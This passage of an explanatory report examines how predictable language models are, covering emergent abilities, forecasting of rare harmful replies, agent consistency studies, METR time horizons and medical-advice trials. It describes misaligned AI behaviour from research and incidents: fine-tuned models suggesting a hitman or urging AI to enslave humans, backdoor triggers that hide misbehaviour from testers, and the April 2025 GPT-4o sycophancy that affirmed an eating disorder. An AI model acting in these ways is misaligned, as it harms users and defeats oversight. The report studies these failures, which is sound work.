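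Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness comes from how researchers score the answers. The usual scoring gives a sum no credit unless every digit is right. Suppose a model has a chance *p* of getting each digit right, and the answer has four digits. If the digits are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is *p*⁴:

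| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all four right |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8% |
| 53% | 7.9% |
| 95% | 81.5% |

The right-hand column looks much like GPT-3's record on addition, although the left-hand column shows no sudden jump. (The percentages are only an illustration, and in real sums one wrong digit can make another more likely.) As Quanta Magazine reported, Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models got steadily more digits right, so the jump became a gradual improvement when they used a different measure.

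The objection explains only some of the jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on two exams, MMLU and C-Eval, by the probability they gave to the correct answer, which can rise gradually. Performance still rose sharply only once a model's loss fell below a certain level. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues themselves accepted that some jumps might be genuine.

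Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation in which both sides are partly right. They trained hundreds of small models to add, varying only the random seed among models of the same size. The seed determines things like a model's starting weights. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to add the longer numbers and one that had not. The chance of a model being in the successful group rose gradually with size. But most researchers train only one model at each size, because training is expensive, so they see a sudden jump when one size happens to fail and the next happens to succeed. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous measure of error, so the scoring method can't fully explain the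 jumps.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found the same kind of randomness within training. It followed ten training runs at each of five model sizes and linked sudden gains in ability to moments when a model learned which parts of the text to use for a task. The largest model had only 410 million parameters, and nobody can afford to train a leading commercial model ten times to see how often the result differs. The latest review of the dispute over sudden gains, in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others.

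A practical reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that a bookkeeper can't use a total with only three of its four digits correct. For her, GPT-3 went from useless to fairly useful somewhere between 13 and 175 billion parameters, even if its accuracy on individual digits improved smoothly.

For a company about to release a model, though, I would not put much weight on either answer.

Tests before release miss some harms because testers cannot try every possible input. The large model already exists by then, so testers can check directly whether it can do a task such as addition. They don't have to rely on the disputed idea that small models reveal what a large one will do.

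### No failures in 3,000 trials

Even if testers ask the right question and the model answers safely every time, it could still fail many times after release. If a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about *e*^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *pn* is about 3, so if the failure rate were above 3/*n*, testers would see a failure at least 95 times in 100.

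Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Surgeons may think an operation is safer than it is because they have read a report of it with no complications, or have had no disasters themselves. Cook (2010) applies the rule to proofreading in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*. Someone who finds no typos in 20 pages can conclude only that fewer than 15 per cent of pages have one.

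After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.1 per cent. In a service with 10 million uses a day, a rate at that limit would mean 10,000 failures a day. Testers would need about 30 million trials without a failure to lower the limit to one failure a day.

The true rate may be much lower, or zero, because 3/*n* is an upper bound and not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a deliberately cautious figure can lead to poor decisions later, and recommends taking account of whatever else is known. If last year's version of a model ran for months without this failure, its developer can reasonably expect far fewer than 10,000 failures a day. But the rule also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use, and a model may fail much more often on the requests that the testers left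 out.

### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from a small test. An ordinary test records whether each reply was harmful, whereas they estimate the chance that a given request will produce a harmful reply, which they call its elicitation probability. A tester can do this by running the request many times or, with less computation, by using the probabilities that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. A request that produces a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries would almost certainly pass an ordinary test, but it is much more worrying than one that does so once in a million.

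Much of the danger comes from the few worst requests, and a larger set of requests will usually contain a worse one. Jones and colleagues found that this worsening follows a pattern. If *p* is the elicitation probability of the worst request, then −ln *p* shrinks by roughly the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of working, and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. That reduces −ln *p* by a third, and the tester can carry on from there:

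| Number of requests | −ln *p* for the worst | Chance that the worst one works | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

The method fits a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Its justification is extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

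To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then compared forecasts made from small samples with results from much larger ones. Forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 per cent of the time. Across all the sample sizes and models in their main comparison, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method based on a bell curve.

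The average error across that comparison was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Many of these errors concerned tiny probabilities, and the average gap between forecast and truth was under two percentage points. But tiny probabilities matter when a service handles billions of requests.

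Most of these forecasts were of the chance that a model would produce one exact sentence. This takes little compute to measure but leaves out every other way of saying the same thing. In a smaller and more realistic trial, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They correctly predicted 75 per cent of the time whether the worst request would work more than half the time. They also had some success with multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where they varied the system prompt.

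Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of about a thousand at most, because checking a forecast for a billion requests would mean running a billion requests. They also drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, but they point out that real attackers change their approach when one fails, and that users find new uses for a model as it improves. The method also needs somebody to say in advance which behaviour to look for.

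### A narrow change with broad effects

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), which followed the team's first report of February 2025, describes an effect that would have been hard to name in advance. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a fairly small set of examples, usually to adapt it to one job. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it.

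The version of GPT-4o that Betley and colleagues trained wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as they expected. But its answers on subjects unrelated to programming also changed. When a user complained of being fed up with their husband, it suggested a hitman. When another asked for philosophical thoughts, it answered that AI should enslave humans. On eight questions the researchers selected, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or malicious in ways its makers never intended. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

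Betley and colleagues trained several other models for comparison. Models trained on secure code, or on examples of complying with harmful requests, did not show the effect. In the most telling comparison, the training examples contained the same flawed code, but the users openly asked for it, for instance for teaching. That model did not become broadly misaligned either, so the code alone can't be responsible. The researchers suspect that the apparent intent behind the examples matters. An assistant that slips flaws into an unsuspecting user's work is behaving maliciously, and a model trained on such examples may learn to act maliciously in general as well as to write flawed code.

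A company that fine-tuned a model for programming would test how well it programmed. It might also check that the model still refused harmful requests, which the insecure-code models usually did. These models misbehaved more when the researchers asked for answers in the form of Python code, and even some that had seemed normal under ordinary questioning misbehaved when asked this way. The researchers could also train a model to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the request, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would find nothing wrong.

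Testing on a small model first might not reveal the problem, because the effect was almost absent from weaker models but reached about 50 per cent in GPT-4.1, a newer model than GPT-4o. Inspecting the training data can also miss problems. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a model can become misaligned by training on number sequences from a misaligned model, even after researchers remove numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

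These results do not show that a fifth of ordinary conversations with such a model would go wrong. Betley and colleagues selected the questions, used another language model to judge the answers, and accept that their tests may not predict harm in practice. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also describe the effect as uneven across questions. In one follow-up study that Betley and colleagues cite, the effect appeared only when at least 75 per cent of the code examples were insecure, and a little further training on good examples greatly reduced it. A few bad examples in a large set are therefore unlikely to make a model malicious in this way.

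### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Two months after that first report, OpenAI unintentionally changed ChatGPT's character with an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) in check.

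The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations to celebrate the hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

The update had generally done well on the stored sets of questions that OpenAI uses to check things like maths, coding and personality. The small number of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec discourages it.

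Expert testers also talked to the model. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but some said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers. It released the update because the users who had tried it responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

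The flattery was common enough for users to notice within days, and measuring it in a few hundred conversations would probably have revealed it, so sample size had little to do with this failure. The A/B test was a poor check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up button that had helped to cause the problem, and a model that has learned to please people will do well on that measure.

By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The system prompt may also have contributed to the problem. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on the model's design, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let personality or reliability problems block a release,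 even when the only evidence is a tester's impression.

OpenAI also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than it had seen even a year earlier. This had not been a primary focus of its safety work, and it said it would now treat such use with great care. Flattery can do more harm here than when someone wants help with a spreadsheet, because a person deciding whether to stop taking medication or leave a marriage may act on it. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

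## Do more capable models become more predictable?

Many of these problems would matter less if they faded as models improved. Users of a model that never made mistakes would have none to predict, so greater capability must eventually bring greater predictability. Current models are far from that point, and researchers have begun to measure whether their behaviour becomes more consistent as their scores rise. The answer depends largely on whether the tasks stay the same as models improve or also become longer and harder.

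### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues measured their four parts of reliability in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models were released between early 2024 and 2026, and the newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model worked as an agent on two sets of tasks. The first was the 165 tasks in the validation split of GAIA, a set of general tasks that require web searches, work on files and several steps of reasoning. The second came from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service desk where the agent talks to a customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in the remaining 24, such as wrong answers in the marking key.

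Every agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, which leaves only small variations from the servers. Suppliers don't offer that setting for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The researchers also reworded each request in five ways, made tools fail a fifth of the time, and changed details such as date formats. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was. A separate language model then searched the record for broken rules, such as failing to check a customer's identity.

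This gave them 12 measures:

| | What they measured | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome; types of action; order of actions; cost | Little |
| Robustness | Failing tools; changed formats; reworded requests | Most models already did well on tools and formats; modest gains on rewording |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; a combined score | Calibration clearly better; discrimination mixed |
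| Safety | How often the agent broke rules; how much harm followed | Fewer violations |

Rabanser and colleagues' overall score, which averages everything except safety, rose only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose a lot. The score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. They suggest that steady behaviour is easier on τ-bench because its customer service tasks have a fixed structure, while GAIA's open-ended tasks offer more ways to fail. They accept that the difficulty of the tests or the way they ran them could also explain the difference.

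Newer agents are better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate, but they are not always better at discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to the tasks they get right than to those they get wrong. An agent that reviews 100 pieces of code, gives 70 per cent confidence every time and is right about 70 of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help a programmer tell which 30 reviews are wrong. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench. On GAIA it did not improve noticeably, and in some of the newest models it got worse.

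Most models were robust to tools breaking down or returning data in a new format, yet many still did worse when somebody reworded the request. The safety results were the most encouraging. Newer models broke far fewer rules, and most violations caused little or moderate harm. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

### Two agents with the same accuracy

Consistency of outcome stayed low in all 15 models. It is measured as the average of (2*p* − 1)² across tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on each task. A steady and an erratic agent can again illustrate the measure, this time with each succeeding on 60 per cent of runs over ten tasks. The steady agent always completes the same six tasks and fails the other four, so it scores 1. The erratic one has a 60 per cent chance on every task, so it scores (1.2 − 1)², or 0.04.

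Programmers often report two other figures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. For a task on which an agent succeeds with probability *p*, and assuming that the attempts are independent, they are

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ  and  pass^k = *p*ᵏ

The averages over the ten tasks, with five attempts at each, are very different for the two agents:

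| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 | 60% | 99.0% |
| pass^5 | 60% | 7.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

A programmer who can test the finished code automatically would choose the erratic agent, since at least one of five attempts will almost always work. An airline would not choose it, because if five customers made the same claim for a refund, the agent would approve some and refuse others about 91 per cent of the time. Rabanser and colleagues found similar inconsistency in real agents, which can often solve a task on one run and then fail it on another.

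Running each task only five times makes an erratic agent look more consistent than it is. The agent with a 60 per cent chance of passing each task should score 0.04, but with five runs per task it would score about 0.23 on average, because by chance it will pass or fail some tasks nearly every time. The measured scores therefore probably overstate how consistent real agents are.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues think that a larger model knows more ways to solve a problem and so varies more in which one it uses. Some small models may also look consistent because they fail consistently, since the outcome measure gives a full score to an agent that fails every time. An agent that succeeds on only 10 per cent of runs cannot score below 0.64, however its successes are distributed. This can't explain the whole result, because consistency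 also covers an agent's actions and costs, and failing doesn't automatically raise those scores.

Agents tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, for instance editing a file before or after testing it. Even if the result is the same, anyone auditing the work has to follow a new sequence each time. Costs also varied, especially on GAIA, and for most models they became less predictable as the tasks got harder.

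Some apparent unpredictability came from faults in the tests. Rabanser and colleagues found that nearly all the agents looked more predictable on the 26 sound tasks in τ-bench than on the full benchmark. An agent that is confident and right will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. However, consistency did not reliably improve when they removed the faulty tasks, so wrong answer keys don't explain the low consistency scores.

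The researchers list several limits to the study. Its two sets of tasks cover a small part of what agents do, and only 26 of the tasks involve customer service. The researchers used only one program per set to connect the models to tools, and another program might have given different results. They used a language model to judge safety, so that model's unreliability affects the safety results. They also warn that a temperature of zero may make some agents look more predictable than they would be at the higher setting they need to do their best work.

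### Does a model make the same mistake twice?

A refund agent that always refuses claims from one airport has a fault that its owner can find and fix. If it refuses one claim in ten at random, there is no such pattern to look for. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, work done in a research fellowship at Anthropic, measured how much of a model's error is of each sort. They used an old formula from statistics:

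error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that is the same on every run, and variance is the part that changes from run to run. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always errs in the same way, and 1 if its errors average out to zero.

Hägele and colleagues were interested in more than everyday reliability. Many people who work on AI safety fear a very capable system that steadily pursues a goal its makers never intended. Such a system's errors would be mostly bias. If errors are mostly variance, disasters would look more like industrial accidents. In a blog post about the study, the researchers describe a hypothetical AI that tries to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

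The calculation is easiest to follow with the Brier score, one of three versions they tried. It treats an answer as a list of probabilities and measures its squared distance from the right answer. If *y* is the right answer, *f* the model's answer on one run and *f̄* its average answer over many runs, then

E‖*y* − *f*‖² = ‖*y* − *f̄*‖² + E‖*f̄* − *f*‖²

where E means the average over runs. The first term on the right is bias² and the second is variance.

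If a question has three options, A, B and C, and A is correct, then *y* is (1, 0, 0). A model that always answers B gives (0, 1, 0). Its error is 1² + 1² = 2 on every run. Its average answer equals each single answer, so its variance and error-incoherence are both 0.

Now suppose a model gives the correct answer, A, half the time and splits its errors evenly between B and C. Its error is 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, which averages 1. The bias² is the squared distance from its average answer, (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), to (1, 0, 0), which is 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.375. The remaining 0.625 is variance, and because the total error is 1, the error-incoherence is also 0.625.

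Hägele and colleagues applied this to Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models in several sizes. They generally ran each question at least 30 times. The tasks included taking science and general knowledge exams, fixing real software, and answering questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being switched off. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 answered differently on nearly every run.

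Length had the clearest effect. When the researchers sorted questions by how long the models reasoned about them, the share of error due to variance rose with length for all the models and tasks. In software repair, it also rose as agents took more actions. Because harder questions take longer, the researchers also compared runs on the same question, dividing them into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was about the same in both.

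The effect of model size depended on how hard the questions were. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions but more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, but on the hardest questions their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. The team also trained small models to imitate a simple search for the lowest point of a mathematical function, and these showed the same tendency as they got bigger.

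Averaging reduces variance but not bias. When Hägele and colleagues combined several of o4-mini's answers to the same science question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias did not change. Agents can seldom use this method, because actions such as sending an email cannot be averaged.

### What critics made of the study

Several critics objected to the word "incoherence". Suppose a third model answers A 90 per cent of the time and splits its errors evenly:

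| How the model answers | Total error | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A 50%, B 25%, C 25% | 1 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| A 90%, B 5%, C 5% | 0.2 | 0.185 | 0.925 |

The third model is the most accurate and much steadier than the second, yet it has the highest error-incoherence. The broken model in the first row is rated perfectly coherent. Critics pointed out that a very powerful system with a tiny bias and a slightly larger variance would also count as incoherent, even though it could still cause harm. The researchers accepted some of this criticism. They now refer to incoherence in errors, and the revised blog post explains that they are measuring the nature of a model's errors rather than their number.

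One critic suggested another explanation for why longer runs ended in more varied answers, even with the question held constant. A short argument might plausibly support only one or two of the answers to a question, while a long one could be made to support any of them. The variation would then come from the question, whatever model was answering it. The experiment cannot separate this from a tendency of the models themselves to become less consistent over longer runs.

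Critics also disputed how the team presented its results on model size, arguing that in most of the experiments larger models were no more incoherent than smaller ones, and often less so. The revised post describes the relationship between a model's intelligence and how incoherent its errors are as inconsistent.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, apologised for parts of the original post, which he said the team had written more hastily than the paper, but he defended the study. He argued that the split of error into bias and variance is worth measuring because companies work hard to reduce total error but hardly at all on how it is split. If a model deceived people in pursuit of a hidden goal, its errors would count as bias, because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. He also thinks measured trends are a better guide to far more capable systems than thought experiments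 are. He considers the effect of length extremely robust, regardless of how one interprets the effect of size.

Error-incoherence is the wrong figure to start with when judging whether better models are steadier, because it can rise while both bias and variance fall, as happens between the second and third rows of the table. But the effect of length is useful to know even if its cause is unclear. When a model fails at a long job, running it again will often produce a different failure, so a tester's list of last week's failures may not include next week's.

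### Why long tasks are harder to rely on

Variance usually accumulates as an agent works, according to Hägele and colleagues, unless something corrects it. The simplest case is an agent that must complete *n* steps, has the same chance *q* of getting each one right, and cannot recover from a mistake. Its chance of finishing the job is *q*ⁿ:

| Chance of success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
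|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If the agent completes each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, it has an even chance of finishing a job of 69 steps. Raising that rate to 99.5 per cent, an improvement that would be hard to notice on single steps, doubles that length to 138 steps.

Real mistakes are less regular. An agent that is 99 per cent accurate but notices and repairs half of its errors is effectively 99.5 per cent accurate, even though it makes just as many. But an uncorrected error stays in the text the model reads, where it can lead to others, as happened in the long conversations about snowballs.

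METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Its 80 per cent horizon is the length at which METR predicts success 80 per cent of the time, and METR's chart shows both. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the time a human needs.

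Time horizons have lengthened quickly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the 50 per cent horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5. METR then found a mistake in its model of the data, and *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting it lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. It considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that are long enough.

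A horizon of 16 hours sounds like two days of work that a manager could hand over, but it means an even chance of failure. How much shorter the job must be for a stricter standard depends on how failures build up. They might be equally likely in every hour of the work. Or the odds of success might halve each time the task doubles in length, which is a simple case of the kind of curve METR fits. For a model with a 50 per cent horizon of exactly 16 hours, the two assumptions give similar answers:

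| Required success rate | Failure equally likely in every hour | Odds halve when length doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 4 hours |
| 95% | 71 minutes | 51 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 10 minutes |

These are illustrations, not METR's estimates, since the steepness of the real curve has to come from the data. They still show why the same model can seem astonishing in a demonstration, which needs only one success on a long task, and disappointing at work, where an employer may need 99 successes in 100 attempts.

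The growth in horizons is nonetheless good evidence that more capable models are more reliable on tasks of a given length. By the second rule in the table, a model with a 60-minute horizon completes half of all one-hour tasks, while a newer model with a 320-minute horizon completes about 84 per cent of them. But a user who relied on the longer horizon to give the newer model five-hour tasks would again see it fail about half the time, and would lose more work with each failure.

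A time horizon also does not distinguish a steady agent from an erratic one, because the curve combines all tasks and runs. An agent that completes the same eight out of ten four-hour tasks every time would look identical on METR's chart to one with an 80 per cent chance on each. Horizons can therefore grow severalfold while Rabanser and colleagues find little change in consistency.

### Steady attitudes to risk

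Some evidence suggests that a model's character is easier to predict than its individual results. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 people and six models from different companies, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. Each person and model did three unrelated tasks: flying a simulated drone through hidden winds, deciding how urgently patients needed treatment, and dividing money between safer and riskier investments.

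In each task the model both rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision. This let Sun and colleagues separate how risky a model judged a situation to be from how much risk it would accept. Two doctors, for example, may agree that a patient's condition is serious but disagree about whether to send her to the front of the queue. The researchers fitted a curve relating each model's decisions to the danger it reported, and used the area under the curve as a measure of its attitude to risk.

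Most of the models behaved consistently when the same situation was repeated. For similar danger ratings, Sonnet 4.5 made its usual choice 99.7 per cent of the time on average, DeepSeek V3.2 95.3 per cent and Grok 4 80.3 per cent. Grok 4's figure fell to 66 per cent in cases involving patients. Qwen3-Max usually made the same choice for a given danger rating, but its repeated ratings of one drone flight varied widely.

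Attitudes to risk also carried over from one task to another. Apart from Grok 4, the models ranked in the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the boldest of the six in the drone task but the most cautious in the tasks involving patients and money. How sharply a model changed its decision as danger increased was not stable across tasks. The models were also much more alike than the people were, and Sun and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback pulls them towards an average attitude.

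On this evidence, a hospital that knew how cautious a model was with investments could make a reasonable guess about how cautiously it would treat patients compared with rival models, but the guess would have been badly wrong for one of the six models, Grok 4. Excluding Grok 4 after seeing the results also makes the rankings look more consistent than they are. With it included, the ranking on the drone task had a correlation of 0.33 with the ranking on either of the other tasks, which could easily be chance with only six models. The finding also covers only how the models rank against each other, so a model could be more cautious than its rivals in every task and still take very different risks from one task to another.

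These results are compatible with the low consistency that Rabanser and colleagues found, because a model can have a steady attitude to risk while its success at booking a flight varies from run to run. A steady attitude can also be a bad one. For example, a model that always underestimates how serious chest pain is would be predictable, and nearly all of its error would be bias.

The study provides little evidence on whether more capable models are more predictable, because it tested one model per company and did not compare sizes or generations. Sun and colleagues conclude that capability and attitude to risk are separate, since models with similar scores on ordinary tests took different risks. If they are right, a buyer cannot use a model's test scores to predict how much risk it will take.

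### Will greater capability settle the matter?

The most optimistic view is that reliability needs no separate study because sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. Arithmetic partly supports this. An agent that succeeds on 99 per cent of runs must score at least 0.96 for consistency of outcome, however its failures are distributed. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by reporting complete certainty every time.

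Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only when accuracy is perfect. They expect models to keep falling short of that, because models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder tests as the old ones become easy. Meanwhile, two agents with equal accuracy can differ in whether people can predict which tasks they will fail. An agent can also do very well on a test and then fail when a customer words the same request differently.

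The point about harder tests is weaker for a job that stays the same. Handling an airline's refunds does not get harder when someone publishes a new benchmark, and a model that improves every year may eventually do it almost perfectly. The optimists are probably right about the direction for such jobs. The gains on τ-bench, whose tasks resemble this kind of work, were better than those on GAIA.

Rewording is the more serious problem for them, because it also affects jobs that stay the same. An accuracy of 99 per cent on a test may not carry over to customers' requests, which customers word in their own way. Even if it does, it may not be enough for work that an agent repeats many times. An agent with a 99 per cent chance of handling a certain kind of claim correctly has a 37 per cent chance of getting 100 of them right in a row.

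## What happens when people use a model for work it was not designed to do?

People often give language models work without first testing whether they can do it. An airline that wants an agent to handle refunds can test it on refunds, but someone with a bad headache, a lawyer short of time or an official with thousands of contracts to review opens a general-purpose model and types in the job. The best evidence of the results comes from medical advice, emotional support, legal research and government spending.

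### Medical advice

OpenAI built GPT-4o as a general assistant. According to the summary of its policy in *Do No Harm?* (2026), the company did not specifically design its models to offer medical guidance, and nobody should use them for diagnosis or emergencies. Even so, surveys cited in CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* suggest that roughly one adult in six asks a chatbot about health at least monthly.

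Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how well chatbots help people with medical decisions in a randomised trial, published in Nature Medicine in February 2026. Working with doctors, they wrote ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. The scenarios included a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly out of breath (University of Oxford, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, 2026). The 1,298 participants, all in Britain, had to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. Some discussed the scenario with GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R. The control group relied on their usual sources, such as a search engine, the National Health Service website or their own experience.

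The researchers also gave the scenarios straight to the models, with no participant in between. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the results:

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using a chatbot did no better than the control group. Compared with the models alone, they were about 60 percentage points worse at identifying the condition but only about 12 points worse at choosing what to do, because the models were already poor at that. Better communication between people and chatbots could therefore close much of the first gap but little of the second, which also depends on how accurately the model recommends going to hospital.

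The team read about 30 of the conversations closely to see what went wrong. Participants often left out important details because they didn't know what the chatbot needed. The replies frequently mixed good and bad suggestions, and people without medical training struggled to tell them apart. Two participants had the scenario about bleeding on the brain. One described a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and the "worst headache ever", and the chatbot correctly told them to go to hospital. The other reported the same symptoms but called the headache "terrible", and the chatbot advised lying down in a dark room.

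Doctors learn to treat "the worst headache of my life" as a warning sign of this kind of bleeding, so the wording probably mattered. Chance may have mattered too, since the same words can get different replies on different runs, and one pair of conversations isn't enough to separate the two effects. Either way, a doctor who heard "terrible" would have asked how bad the headache was and how suddenly it had started.

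About half of the mistakes seemed to come from the users, according to CNA Lifestyle. In UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji also lists faults on both sides. People gave incomplete information or misread the answer, while models focused too much on a single term or responded differently to similar symptoms. But this division somewhat understates the models' share of the problem. Patients have always given doctors incomplete information, and a system designed for patients would ask for what was missing. A general assistant tends to answer whatever it has received, as the models did when Laban and colleagues gave them the snowball problem one piece at a time.

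The participants were not ill, and Ethan Goh of Stanford University says people may talk differently about their own symptoms. The models tested are also out of date. OpenAI replied that the models now behind ChatGPT are significantly better at health questions, citing internal data that outsiders can't check. Newer models may well score higher in both rows of the table, but the gap between the rows was so large that the trial still gives a reason to distrust any claim about patients based on how a model performs alone.

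### Emotional support

In a poll by the charity Mental Health UK, 37 per cent of British adults, and 64 per cent of those aged 25 to 34, said they had used a chatbot for mental health support. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports these figures in *7 ways we're trusting AI too much* and adds that nobody designed the tools for this purpose. That is true of ChatGPT, but some companies market other chatbots as therapists.

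Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, tested both sorts. They first read ten guides that medical bodies use to train therapists and identified 17 features of good care, such as not stigmatising clients and not going along with delusions. They put these features into the system prompt of the general models to give those models the best chance of doing well.

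In one experiment, Moore and colleagues tested for stigma by describing a person with depression, alcohol dependence, schizophrenia or everyday troubles, then asking the model questions such as whether it would be willing to work closely with that person. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38 per cent of the time and the largest Llama 3.1 model 75 per cent, though neither did so for everyday troubles. The researchers accept that survey answers may not predict how a model would treat a client. Some answers are also hard to interpret, because one question asked about the person marrying into the model's family.

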